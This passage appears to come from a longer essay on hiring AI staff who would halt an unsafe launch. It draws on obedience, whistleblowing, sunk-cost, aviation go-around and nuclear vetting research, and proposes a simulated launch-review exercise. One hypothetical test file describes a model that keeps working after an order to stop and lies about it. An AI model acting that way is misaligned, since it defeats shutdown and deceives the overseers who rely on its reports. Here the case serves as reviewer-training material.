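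The Amsterdam results don't support this either, since reporting there correlated slightly positively with conscientiousness (.11) and agreeableness (.07). Also, the game show's rules and host both demanded that the shocks continue, whereas a company might have a written rule that three unexplained failures stop a launch. A conscientious reviewer might be the first to apply that rule, even if the head of product objects. It would therefore be rash to reject conscientious applicants for a job that involves checking test logs, but the company shouldn't treat a high conscientiousness score as a sign that they would halt, and it shouldn't award points for agreeableness.

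### A plank that seems about to break

Many people don't warn others of a danger, even when they could do so without disobeying anyone. In *Walking the Plank* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2019), participants in London believed they were taking part in research on creativity. They had five minutes to think of uses for a plank and four blocks of wood, and were given a note with the maximum weight the plank could carry. A research assistant then said they would try out the previous participant's ideas, one of which was to lay the plank across two chairs and sit on it as a bench. The plank could actually hold at least 125 kg, but the participants didn't know that.

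The first study had 129 participants, some of whom received a note giving the plank's weight limit as 45 kg. Of those who knew the limit, 40% objected before anyone sat down, compared with 20% of the rest. In half the set-ups, participants had to sit on the plank themselves, but this made no significant difference to how often they spoke up. A few of those who sat kept some weight on their feet without saying so.

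For the second study, with 69 people, the researchers used a bendier plank, lowered the limit to 42 kg and always had the assistant sit on it. For the third, with 75 people, they lowered the limit to 30 kg and turned the bench into a footbridge, which the assistant set out to walk across. The table covers participants who knew the limit. People in the first study count as having seen a danger if their estimates implied that the plank would break, and people in the other two if they said afterwards that they had been concerned.

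| Study | Participants | Saw a danger | Share of these who warned | Share of the others who warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 50 | 42% | 33% |
| 2 | 68 | 28 | 43% | 20% |
| 3 | 75 | 51 | 51% | 29% |

About half of the worried people in each study said nothing, though a warning would have caused them only a moment's awkwardness. In the third study, worried people who kept quiet were more afraid of looking like a trouble-maker, offending the assistant or making a mistake than those who spoke up. The true share who kept quiet may be higher, because participants reported their worry after seeing the plank hold, and some could have forgotten it or played it down.

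Seven of the 33 people who gave a warning in the third study said they had not been concerned. An observer who counted only warnings would credit them with spotting a danger they hadn't seen, just as a test with no safe launches can make reviewer B's judgement look better than it is.

Participants in the last two studies also said whether they had raised a concern. Their answers contradicted the observers' record in 23% of cases in the second study and 19% in the third. In the second study, people said they had given a warning when they hadn't much more often than they overlooked one they had given. The errors in the third study leaned the same way, but this may have been chance. The first study included a short questionnaire with statements such as "I pointed out problems when they appeared". Agreement with these statements was almost uncorrelated with whether people had spoken up.

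Unlike the Amsterdam students, who mispredicted what they would do, some of these participants were wrong about what they had done only minutes earlier, which is a problem for interviewers who ask about past behaviour. Four in five answered correctly, so such questions are still likely to be more useful than hypothetical ones. But the participants were not applying for a job, and a candidate describing something from three years ago has had longer to misremember it and has more incentive to do so.

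Observers also had to decide what counted as a warning. Some participants shouted at the assistant to stop or blocked the way, and others asked how heavy the assistant was or remarked that "this should be safe for a kid". An interviewer who expects candour to sound blunt could easily overlook a remark like that.

### Screening for the people who would act

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 candidates and 23% of them would refuse or report, as in the Amsterdam experiment. The company develops a screen that passes 70% of those people and wrongly passes 20% of the others.

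| | Would act | Would comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 161 | 154 | 315 |
| Rejected | 69 | 616 | 685 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only about half of those who pass would act in a case like this, though that is more than double the share among all candidates. If two reviewers decide separately and either can halt a launch, the chance that at least one would act rises to about 76%. The company would also get more needless halts, and the benefit would shrink if the reviewers influenced each other's decisions.

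Even this screen is optimistic, because it would need a validity of nearly .7. If a structured interview predicted acting as well as it predicts job performance, with a validity of .42, and passed the same number of candidates, only about 38% of those who passed would act. Screening is harder still if suitable candidates must both refuse and report, as only 3% of the Amsterdam students did. At that base rate, the hypothetical screen would pass about eight unsuitable people for every suitable one.

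The 23% comes from students dealing with a stranger, so the share among AI staff could be quite different. The students gave up almost nothing by refusing, while an AI employee may own shares worth millions and will have to keep working with the same colleagues. Both would tend to make refusal rarer. On the other hand, a launch reviewer has training and access to the test results, and objecting is part of the job. Fischer and colleagues define whistleblowing to exclude reports that a person's role requires, and much of that literature is therefore not about people in the reviewer's position.

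Workplace surveys suggest that the figure is not absurd. Of employees who had seen wrongdoing, 26% at a military base and 39% in the Australian public sector said they had reported it, according to studies that Fischer and colleagues cite. But these figures are self-reported, and the plank experiments give some reason to think that people describe their own conduct too favourably.

Each experiment also recorded only one decision per person, which is a poor measure of a lasting tendency. Someone who usually complies may have refused in Amsterdam because the experimenter annoyed her. If a single decision had a reliability of .25, a true correlation of .40 between a trait and the tendency to act would appear as only .20, which may explain some of the weak personality results. An employer who staged a test of each candidate's willingness to refuse would have the same problem, because the test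 would also yield one decision per person. Simulations in which the same people decide several times can show how consistent they are.

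## Simulated decisions to stop a project or launch

An employer that doubts what candidates say about their willingness to stop a project could give them a simulated failing project and watch what they do. Psychologists have staged such decisions since the 1970s in research on escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a course of action despite signs that stopping would be better. Most of them studied the situations that make people persist, so they learned much less about which people are prone to it.

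### An investment that goes wrong

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play an executive at a company with falling income. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, reused his text, which runs as follows:

1. The company can give $10 million of extra development money to only one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some participants choose the division, and others read that somebody else chose it.
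2. Participants see the next five years of results. In one version the chosen division has become profitable and the other is still losing money. In the other version it is the reverse.
3. Participants divide another $20 million between the two divisions as they like.

Students in Staw's experiment gave far more money to a failing division if they had chosen to fund it earlier themselves. A launch reviewer who approved a test plan could be in a similar position when odd results suggest that the plan tested too little.

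An employer couldn't use this exercise as a hiring test, though. Staw measured escalation as a difference between groups, and each person made the final decision only once. A candidate who puts $13 million into a failing division may be defending her earlier choice, or she may think the weaker division needs the money more.

The effect has also been hard to repeat. Białek and colleagues analysed answers from 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than in the original study, and found that people put more money into whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. However, they left out a step in which Staw's students wrote a short justification of their first choice. This could matter, because people may find it harder to abandon a decision they have just defended in writing. FORRT's replication register entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists this attempt as failed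 and another as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a later attempt, found partial support.

Responsibility may also affect persistence less directly than Staw thought. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments in which people who had made the first decision liked the chosen option more, and this liking accounted for their persistence. People who had not made the decision but preferred the same option reinvested about as much. A reviewer who had no part in building a model could therefore be slow to stop it because she thinks it is good.

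The usual advice is to have someone new decide whether to continue. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for it (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*). But in the three experiments of *Vicarious entrapment*, newcomers put more money into a failing programme if they had taken the first decision-maker's perspective or depended on that person. A reviewer who spends time with the launch team every day may therefore be biased towards continuing, even if they had no part in the original decision.

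### Money already spent

The sunk-cost effect, one cause of escalation, is the tendency to continue something because of money already spent that can't be recovered. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled 100 samples, 62 of them about whether to continue a project. In those 62, people with high sunk costs were on average 0.44 standard deviations more inclined to continue than people with low or no sunk costs. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one with high sunk costs would be more inclined to continue about 62% of the time.

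Results varied widely around the average. After allowing for factors such as age and study type, Roth and colleagues still estimated a between-study variance of 0.63, or a standard deviation of about 0.8. If true effects are normally distributed with that spread, more than a quarter of settings would show no sunk-cost effect or a reversed one. In one computer game they cite, players sailed to islands to dig for treasure and mostly ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging.

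A short exercise would probably understate the problem on a real AI project, because the sunk cost effect was larger when a long time had passed between the first investment and the later decision, and larger in surveys and field studies than in imagined scenarios. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found stronger effects when the project involved information technology. A company that has spent months training a model fits these conditions, but the studies mostly concern projects that lose money. An unsafe model may be very profitable, and the harm may fall on other people.

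A company can't assume that training in economics protects people from the sunk-cost effect. In decisions about continuing a project, familiarity with economic reasoning was associated with an effect 0.37 standard deviations smaller, but the true difference could be anywhere from 0.93 smaller to 0.20 larger.

### Which people stop

If some people reliably escalate less than others, an employer could look for them. Białek and colleagues tested two plausible signs of such people, numeracy and cognitive reflection. Cognitive reflection is the habit of checking an answer that comes to mind too easily, and they measured it with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. They found no detectable link between either trait and how people divided the money. But the experiment produced no escalation for either trait to explain, so this is only weak evidence that candidates with these traits are no better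 at stopping.

Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, gave people the version of Staw's exercise in which their own choice fails. People who believed that outside forces largely control their lives cut the failing division's funding, as did those who tended to dwell on threats. People who believed that they control their own lives, and those who tended to push threats out of mind, split the money about evenly. This result is awkward for employers, who might favour candidates who believe in their own control, but it comes from a small literature and a single imaginary company.

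More recent studies don't give a usable profile either. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) lists several. In one, people focused on gains and ideals escalated less than others, but in another, such people escalated more when a project was nearly complete, which is when a launch reviewer has to decide. In a third, people with a growth mindset, who believe ability can improve with effort, escalated more.

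Nickel and colleagues also ran two experiments comparing innovation managers whose previous mistake was continuing a bad project with those whose previous mistake was dropping a good one. The mistake of continuing made managers expect to regret continuing again, and those who were not strongly focused on avoiding losses then escalated their commitment less. The mistake of dropping a good project made managers expect to regret stopping, and those who were strongly focused on gains then escalated more.

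A reviewer's willingness to halt a project or launch could change within months of starting the job. If her first halt turns out to be needless, and everyone knows it, she may be slower to order a second. A hiring exercise would measure her willingness before she had any such experience.

### The same people in a different role

An older role-play more closely resembles a decision about a dangerous launch. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, Armstrong used a case in which groups played the managers of a company whose drug, Panalba, had proved dangerous, and decided what to do about it. None of the 57 groups in the standard version would withdraw the drug, and 79% took active steps to prevent its removal. When people outside the role-play judged that decision in a questionnaire, 97% called it irresponsible.

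Armstrong then changed the role so that managers would feel responsible to all of the groups affected by the company. Only 22% of 116 groups now chose the most irresponsible option, compared with 79% before. It is hard to think of a personality test that would make that much difference. Even a perfect screen that picked the better half of candidates could not turn 79% into 22%, because at least 58% of those it picked would still have acted irresponsibly in the standard role. (Armstrong counted groups, so this treats each group as if it were one candidate.)

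The result also affects how an employer should write an exercise. If the instructions tell candidates to put safety first, most of them will, and the exercise will measure little beyond whether they understood the instructions. Even a good reviewer may comply if told to protect the company's revenue. It is fairest to use the company's real launch policy and job description, even if they are vague about who can block a launch.

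### Bad news on software projects

Software projects are the setting most like AI work, since the people who approve the product cannot see much of it. Mark Keil, Jeff Smith and other researchers have studied why staff keep quiet about troubled projects, a silence they call the mum effect. In their role-playing experiments, participants read about a software project with a serious fault and say whether they would report it. The researchers vary details such as how much damage a failure would do.

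Michael Cuellar, Keil and colleagues have studied how people respond to bad news, in work on what they call the deaf effect. The participant plays a manager who hears the bad news and has to decide whether to carry on. One question is how much that decision depends on the messenger's credibility.

These experiments have the same weakness as the Amsterdam survey, because participants only say what they would do. They are mainly useful for suggesting which situations to stage for candidates. Two OpenAI employees sent a warning by email, and executives replied. An exercise that only asks candidates to send a warning would not test how they respond to one. Candidates for senior posts should also have to respond to a warning, perhaps a correct but badly written one from a junior colleague.

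### Scenes with a senior person who is wrong

Hospitals and airlines train staff in simulators that can stage situations in which someone should object or stop. In an anaesthesia simulation with a mannequin as the patient, an actor playing a senior doctor may order something that would harm the patient, and the trainee has to object or comply. In a flight simulator, the weather can worsen until the crew should break off the landing.

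A simple score records only whether the trainee objected, while a finer one distinguishes between saying nothing, hinting, objecting once, objecting again after being overruled, and refusing. The finer score suits launch review because a reviewer who hints at a problem and then signs off has not stopped the launch. But it is harder to apply, because raters must decide whether "are you sure about that dose?" is a question or an objection.

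Raters can seem to agree better than they do. Suppose two raters watch 100 trainees, each marks 80 as having objected, and they agree about 84. If they had marked 80 each at random, they would still have agreed about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, counts only the part above chance:

kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

That is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which is poor for a decision about somebody's career.

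Even if raters agree perfectly, a simulator score measures only how a trainee behaves when she expects something to go wrong. To find out whether it predicts conduct at work, researchers would have to follow the same trainees into real operating theatres and cockpits and record what they did when a senior colleague was wrong. Such moments are rare and seldom written down, which is a problem for AI companies too.

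### Why one exercise is not enough

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in various settings. They reported in 1928 that a child who cheated on one kind of test was only slightly more likely than others to be dishonest in another setting.

Adults making business decisions can be inconsistent too. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which one group of participants showed a sunk-cost effect in imagined scenarios and the opposite effect in a task where they had to act.

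Weak correlations between single situations don't mean that there is no disposition to measure. They mean that one observation contains mostly other things, such as the candidate's mood or whether she happened to know about the type of fault in the file. Over many exercises these other things partly cancel out. Let r be the correlation between any two exercises. In standard units, the part of each score that reflects the shared disposition then has a variance of r, and the rest has a variance of 1 − r. When you add up k exercises, the shared part grows in step and has a variance of k²r. The rest is unrelated from one exercise to the next, so its variance is only k(1 − r). The reliability of the total is the shared part divided by the whole:

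k²r / (k²r + k(1 − r)) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. If single exercises correlate .2 with each other, sixteen of them together have a reliability of (16 × .2) / (1 + 15 × .2) = 3.2/4 = .8, which is respectable for a test. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for turning correlations into chances, with the square root of the reliability as the correlation.

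| Exercises | Reliability of the total | Chance that a candidate in the top half of scores is in the top half on the disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | 65% |
| 4 | .50 | 75% |
| 8 | .67 | 80% |
| 16 | .80 | 85% |

An employer would benefit from exercises that correlate more strongly with each other. If any two exercises correlate .4, six are enough for a reliability of .8. Making the exercises more alike is the easy way to raise the correlation, but six near-copies of one launch review could measure how well a candidate knows one kind of log file.

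The formula also does not show what the exercises all measure. If confident talkers do well in all sixteen, the total will reliably measure confident talking.

### A launch-review exercise

An AI company could build an exercise from the case of the three odd test runs. Each round might take 90 minutes:

1. The candidate reads a test plan, approves it and writes two sentences explaining why. This puts back the step that Białek and colleagues left out.
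2. She receives the results of 200 runs. Nearly all are good, three look bad, and the full logs are there if she wants them. The launch is due at the end of the session.
3. She writes a provisional decision with her reasons.
4. An actor playing a colleague phones and argues with her for ten minutes, without offering any new evidence.
5. She writes a final decision and a short note to the launch team.

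The company prepares several files that look alike at first glance and have different answers in the logs.

| File | What really happened in the three runs | What the caller wants | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model received the order to stop, kept working and lied about it | Launch | Halt |
| 2 | The model stopped, and a backup script did the later work | Launch | Launch |
| 3 | As in file 1, but a junior tester's clumsy memo is the only clue to where to look | Launch | Halt |
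| 4 | A faulty test caused the result, and a repaired test came out clean | Delay | Launch |

The caller in file 4 wants a delay so that candidates don't learn to expect every caller to press for a launch. Experienced reviewers should agree on the right decision for each file before any candidate sees it, and the company should throw out any file on which they can't agree. This excludes the truly uncertain cases, which probably matter most. The company could keep one for discussion without scoring it.

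The provisional decision measures judgement, especially if the candidate also has to cite the log lines that convinced her. Files 1 and 3 test willingness to halt, because a candidate who has correctly decided to halt must keep to that decision after a call that offers no new evidence. The note gives a small sample of candour. In a good note, the candidate mentions the three runs, whatever she decided, and says whether the plan she approved an hour earlier was part of the problem.

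Somebody who always halts gets two files out of four right, the same as a coin toss would on average. But four files are still too few to reliably tell better reviewers from worse ones. Reviewers A and B from the earlier example on signal detection both stop 80% of unsafe launches, but A stops 10% of safe ones and B stops 40%. A would get more files right than B only 54% of the time. They would tie 30% of the time, and B, who has worse judgement, would score higher in the other 16%. Counting each right answer equally also treats a missed danger as no worse than a needless delay. A company that disagrees should set the weights before it sees any scores.

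Some of the escalation research suggests that a recent mistake can change the next decision, so candidates shouldn't learn how they did until they have finished every file. It also suggests that bad news can create an urge to act, so the form should ask for a signature both to launch and to halt, so that neither choice looks like the active one.

Assessors may themselves favour candidates who persist with a failing project. Umphres (2020), in a Harvard dissertation, reports four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults. People rated decision-makers who escalated their commitment after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who didn't, including when real money was at stake. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the course*, ran three further experiments with 3,888 people. They concluded that people trust those who escalate, and that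 this trust is partly justified because those who escalate do behave in a more trustworthy way. An assessor who likes loyal people may therefore mark down a candidate for abandoning a plan she had approved. Two raters who score written answers against a key, without having met the candidate, would be less prone to this bias than an interviewer who gives an overall impression.

### Cost, leaks and the missing stakes

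Using four files would cost roughly $2,300 per finalist, at invented but plausible rates. The actor and the two raters might need 75 minutes per file between them, or five hours for four files, which comes to $750 at $150 an hour. Paying the candidate $100 an hour for six hours adds $600. Having four experts spend two weeks writing and piloting the files would cost another $48,000, or $960 per finalist if there are 50. Sixteen files would cost about $9,200 per finalist on the same assumptions, which is little for a company that offers salaries of up to $850,000. The greater difficulty is that sixteen files would take 24 hours of each candidate's time, and people with other offers may refuse. A company could use four files before hiring and spread the rest over the first year, when they would also serve as training.

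Candidates will talk about the exercise, and some coaches already work at AI companies. The same story leads to different answers, so leaking the story alone does limited harm. A leaked tip such as "check whether the backup script was running" does much more harm, because it gives away the judgement part of file 2. The company could write new causes every few months and keep a few old files for comparison. If scores rise on the old files and stay level on the new ones, the old ones have probably leaked. Candidates would also have to work in the company's office, to rule out live help from AI.

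A candidate has nothing to lose by halting in these simulations. Nobody's shares fall, and she will never see the actor again. Promising her $1,000 for an on-time launch and withholding it if she halts, as the experiment in Paderborn did with €7, would not solve this, because anyone hoping for a job at these salaries would gladly give up $1,000 to look principled. Work samples predict ordinary job performance because they resemble the job, but these simulations leave out an important part of it, the personal loss that halting can bring.

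Failing a simulated halt decision is stronger evidence about a candidate than passing one. If she finds the problem, decides to halt and then gives in to an actor after ten minutes, the company has good reason to worry, because the job would bring much more pressure. Holding firm shows that she can read the logs and argue with a stranger, but she may still approve a launch three years later, when a friend is asking and her shares have just become worth millions.

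## What happens in aviation, oil and nuclear work

Pilots who ignore a danger may die with their passengers, so an airliner in trouble involves personal stakes that a hiring exercise lacks. Recorders also preserve what the crew said and did. Records from aviation and other dangerous work can help show how much depends on whom an employer hired, and how much on rank, incentives and whether anyone listened. These records apply only partly to AI, because a pilot who breaks off a landing usually loses only some fuel and 15 minutes, while an employee at an AI company who approves an unsafe launch may profit from it and be far from the harm.

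### What crews said before 172 accidents

In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) analysed transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, which killed 11,001 people. The transcripts contain 14,128 turns of speech by captains, first officers and flight engineers, where a turn is everything one person says before somebody else speaks. Research assistants marked each turn in which the speaker raised a hazard, then read the next three turns to see how others responded.

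A crew member raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents. One exception was Air India 182, which a bomb destroyed, so the crew may have had nothing to warn about. On average, about 14% of the speaking turns in a transcript contained a warning.

Noort and colleagues infer that people speak up more in real accidents, because people in earlier research raised about 44% of their concerns. But 44% is a share of concerns, while the new figure is the share of accidents in which someone gave at least one warning. If a crew had eight worries and a 44% chance of voicing each, it would voice at least one of them 99% of the time. The recordings therefore show that total silence is rare before a crash, but they can't show how many worries the crew kept to themselves. In the plank experiments, about half of the worried people kept quiet.

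Accident records also omit the warnings that worked. If warnings achieved nothing, 170 crews in danger might give one and all 170 would crash. If warnings prevented 95% of crashes, 3,400 crews might give one and 170 would still crash. With two more crashes in which the crew gave no warning, both cases would produce the same 172 transcripts. Airlines guard their recordings of normal flights and close calls, so the researchers couldn't tell which case was closer to the truth.

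The transcripts do contain many warnings that failed, for several reasons.

| Flight | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| TWA 514 | The first officer complained that the altitude reading kept jumping | The captain was looking for the ground and did not acknowledge the complaint |
| Kalitta 808 | The flight engineer pointed out the low airspeed twice | The others were trying to spot a strobe light and ignored the warnings |
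| Aeroflot 9981 | The co-pilot asked to abandon the landing | The captain asked why, then agreed too late |
| USAF 27 | The co-pilot noticed a lot of birds | The captain agreed, but the crew reacted too slowly |
| SAS 751 | The first officer reported engine trouble | The crew understood, but could not fix engines that had taken in ice |

A captain who listened better might have saved TWA 514, Kalitta 808 or Aeroflot 9981, but on SAS 751, ice was already in the engines when the first officer spoke. Hiring a more candid first officer would not obviously have helped any of these flights, unless that person had spoken sooner or kept raising the concern.

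### Agreement without action

Most responses in the recordings were favourable. The researchers marked only good listening in 82 accidents and repeated poor listening in 33. They write in their discussion that crews often ignored or rejected concerns, but these figures don't support so strong a claim.

The scoring was generous, though. A response earned 2 points for immediate action, 1 for verbal agreement, 0 for silence and −1 for disagreement. Before the crash of Tower Air 41, the first officer doubted that the captain could get much of a run-up. The captain agreed, said they would do the best they could, and carried on, which counted as a favourable response. The same scoring would favour a head of product who agreed that three test runs looked odd but launched anyway.

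LSE's *Listening that saves lives* (2025) presents a newer scoring system that sorts responses to a warning into six types: acting on it, declining to act, asking about it, adding to it, dismissing it and token listening. The paper developed the system from 45 cockpit transcripts and tested it on another 150.

*Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) concludes that engaging with a warning helps a crew form a shared and accurate picture of the danger. *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025), a doctoral thesis on 412 incidents, found that listening helped crews recover that picture after losing it, which made the incidents less severe. The research also covers near-accidents, which fill part of the gap in the crash records. However, a crew with more time can discuss a problem for longer and escape it more often, so some of the benefit may come from the extra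 time.

An AI company could use the six categories to score how candidates for senior posts respond to a junior tester's warning. Asking which runs failed would score higher than thanking the tester for speaking up.

### Rank and national norms

Noort and colleagues report that crews listened less to junior members than to captains. This is plausible, but the printed statistics contain an error. The test value given for this finding would normally correspond to a p-value of about .25, but the paper reports .002.

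Rank had a clearer effect on who spoke up, but the effect depended on the airline's country. The researchers compared countries using Hofstede's power distance index, which scores how far people in a country accept unequal power. In a country scoring 50 points higher than another, the odds that a junior crew member's turn contained a warning were about a third lower, and the odds for a captain were about a third higher. Across all the countries together, rank made no detectable difference.

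A co-pilot's silence may therefore depend partly on what colleagues expect of co-pilots. The evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't know individual pilots' nationalities and used the country where the airline was registered instead. Airlines in different countries may also hire different kinds of people.

Crews also gave fewer warnings in accidents where others responded poorly, but this accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how much they spoke up. Poor listening may discourage warnings, or crews with little time may both warn and listen less.

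In the early 1980s, airlines began training crews to work together and to raise and heed concerns, an approach called crew resource management. In cockpit recordings from accidents after 1981, crews listened better but gave fewer warnings. Warnings may have fallen because a captain who listens the first time doesn't need to be warned again. The training may also have prevented accidents on the flights where it worked best, leaving investigators with recordings from the flights where it failed. These changes appeared only among airlines from countries with low power distance, where people accept hierarchy less readily, so a company can't assume that the same training will work in every office.

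### The landings that pilots should abandon

In a go-around, the pilots abandon a landing, climb away and try again. Airlines normally require one if the aircraft is unstable below a set height, for example because it is too fast or off course.

The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) gives the commonly cited figures that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that pilots abandon about 3% of those. At those rates, 400 out of 10,000 approaches would be unstable, and pilots would go around on 12 of them and try to land from the other 388.

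These pilots already have much of what a launch reviewer would want, including a written rule, the authority to follow it and training in the manoeuvre. In the survey behind the foundation's report, only 3% to 7% of each group of pilots said their company reprimanded people for going around.

*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) describes that survey. The 2,340 pilots who completed it came from around the world, and each recalled one unstable approach. Within the previous five years, 52% of them had both continued an unstable approach to landing and gone around from one, and the survey randomly assigned these pilots to describe one or the other.

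| Average rating, from 1 to 6 | Described a go-around | Described a landing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| I could anticipate a go-around | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| The company would support a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| I am generally willing to challenge the crew | 4.92 | 4.96 |
| We made the right decision | 5.74 | 3.51 |

Pilots were randomly assigned which event to describe, so the two groups should be alike in character. The large gap in perceived risk must therefore come from the events or from how pilots remember them. Those who landed had more often flown in good visibility (85%, against 73% in the other group). They may also have remembered less risk because the landing went well.

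Random assignment balances character between the groups, so this comparison can't show whether some pilots are generally more willing to halt. The pilots who had only ever done one or the other are more informative. Those who had only gone around rated their willingness to challenge the crew at 5.04, and those who had only continued at 4.85. Across all the pilots, the survey found no reliable difference in this willingness between those who described a go-around and those who described a landing.

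That doesn't show that character is irrelevant. In the plank experiments, people's descriptions of themselves hardly matched what they did, and pilots may be no better at describing themselves. Among the pilots with one-sided records, 35% of those who had only gone around flew from bases in South America, compared with 2% of those who had only continued. Their airlines' habits could therefore explain the records as well as their personalities could.

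Pilots who continued the approach gave most weight to their own experience and the crew's competence. They gave very little weight to pressure from the company or air traffic control, and somewhat more to pressure from colleagues. Fewer than half had discussed a go-around. On average, they later agreed slightly that they should not have landed, but they also tended to think their company's criteria were unrealistic. Believing that makes it easier to do the same thing next time.

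Prompting may also have influenced whether crews went around. Among pilots who went around, 56% recalled somebody prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. The comparison is partly circular, since a go-around usually begins with somebody calling for one.

### How often pilots should have stopped

A pilot who ignores a bad rule may have good judgement. Crews report a potentially hazardous outcome in one in ten go-arounds. When 30 pilots flew unstable approaches in a simulator, lowering the decision height from 500 feet to 300 made little difference to their landings, although lowering it to 100 did. Some of the go-arounds that airlines require are therefore probably unnecessary.

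But according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Notice SN-2026/008* (2026), British data from 2024 and 2025 indicate that an unstable approach that pilots continue is 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to trouble. AIN's *Go-Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) reports that the regulator also sees a worsening trend.

An individual pilot can find it hard to notice even a 100-fold difference in risk. Suppose one stable approach in 100,000 ends badly, and one unstable approach in 1,000. A pilot who flies 400 approaches a year will have about 16 unstable ones. If she lands from every one of them for 30 years, she still has a 62% chance that none will end badly. The regulator calls the practice "insidious" because crews can read each uneventful landing as proof that the margin was acceptable. A launch reviewer who approves ten doubtful models without an accident could draw the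 same conclusion, even if she was cautious when the company hired her.

### What airlines changed

Many managers didn't know how rarely their pilots followed the rule. Blajev and Curtis analysed answers from 128 airline managers. The 54 who estimated the compliance rate at their own airline gave an average of 34%, more than ten times the industry rate. The managers who saw the greatest danger were more likely to be in roles where they could only make recommendations.

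A couple of airlines told the project off the record that their rates were close to 100%. If that is true, hiring is unlikely to be the main reason. Suppose 3% of pilots always follow the rule and the rest never do. An airline would have to recruit nearly all its pilots from that 3%, and no test in this field is nearly accurate enough for that. Those airlines are much more likely to have changed what ordinary pilots do.

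Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines set a target for compliance, install automatic alerts and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They also prefer requiring pilots to make calls on every approach, rather than only when something is wrong. If pilots speak only when something is wrong and one says nothing, the other can't tell whether the approach is fine or the silent pilot is afraid to speak. An AI company could likewise make each reviewer state before every launch whether any test failure remains unexplained.

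Air Canada reported a 74% fall in unstable approaches that pilots continued to landing after it tried a revised policy. The policy kept the goal of a stable approach by 500 feet but set a separate limit at 200 feet, which gave pilots more time to correct the aircraft. Part of the fall may therefore reflect a more lenient count. The change also came as the Covid-19 pandemic developed, when lighter traffic may have made approaches easier.

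An AI company could start by listing every test result that met its written threshold for stopping, along with what happened next. If reviewers went ahead in nearly every case, the company would need to find out whether they had misjudged the danger, given way to pressure or stopped believing in the threshold. Replacing the reviewers would help only if the new ones were likely to act differently under the same rules.

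### Permission to stop a job

Oil, gas and construction companies often give workers stop-work authority, permission to halt a job that looks dangerous. US rules from 2013 require offshore oil and gas operations to grant this authority and to let workers use it without fear of reprisal.

Workers may still have reasons to keep quiet, because a written promise not to retaliate doesn't protect them from losing money when they stop work. A contractor might lose the next contract, and a crew might lose a bonus for finishing early. Noort and colleagues cite the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a well blew out in 2010 after contractors failed to raise concerns about a pressure test. An employee who owns shares in an AI company has a similar problem if a delay lowers the share price.

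The number of stoppages is a poor measure of willingness to halt. Forty stoppages in a year may mean that a site has alert workers, or that it has many hazards. To tell the difference, an employer also needs to count the hazards that nobody stopped for. Airlines can do this fairly well because aircraft record speed and height. AI companies can do some of it because tests leave logs, but the logs won't contain a concern that a reviewer never wrote down.

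### Reliability programmes for nuclear and pathogen work

Some employers vet people before giving them access to dangerous materials, then continue to watch them. At US nuclear power plants, the process for a new worker who needs unescorted access runs roughly as follows:

1. The operator checks her identity, past jobs, credit history and references, and uses her fingerprints to look for a criminal record.
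2. She takes a standardised psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist assesses the result, and interviews her if her scores raise concern or the post is especially sensitive.
3. She takes drug and alcohol tests, with further tests at random once she is working.
4. Her supervisors and colleagues watch for worrying behaviour and report it. She must report her own arrests.
5. The operator reviews her conduct each year and repeats some of the background checks every few years.

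The US Department of Energy runs a separate programme for people with access to nuclear weapons and certain nuclear materials, and recertifies each person every year.

Watching people for years gives an employer far more evidence than a single interview. But these programmes screen mainly for signs of sabotage, addiction or impaired judgement. A reviewer could pass every step and still approve a doubtful launch to please the head of product. If the programme doesn't define worrying behaviour carefully, colleagues might even report someone as difficult for objecting often. The nuclear industry relies on a separate rule that forbids employers from punishing workers for raising safety concerns.

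There was a similar debate about researchers who handle dangerous pathogens. In 2008 the FBI concluded that a US Army scientist had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The US biosecurity advisory board then considered whether to recommend a national reliability programme for laboratory staff. In its 2009 report, the board advised against one because it found too little evidence that such measures would reduce the threat from insiders. The board also doubted that personality tests could predict who would become dangerous, and put more weight on a culture in which staff take responsibility and report concerns.

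Saboteurs are so rare that a test for them, such as the polygraph, would mostly flag innocent people. Reluctance to halt a launch is probably much more common, so the board's scepticism doesn't rule out screening for it. A company would still need a test supported by some evidence.

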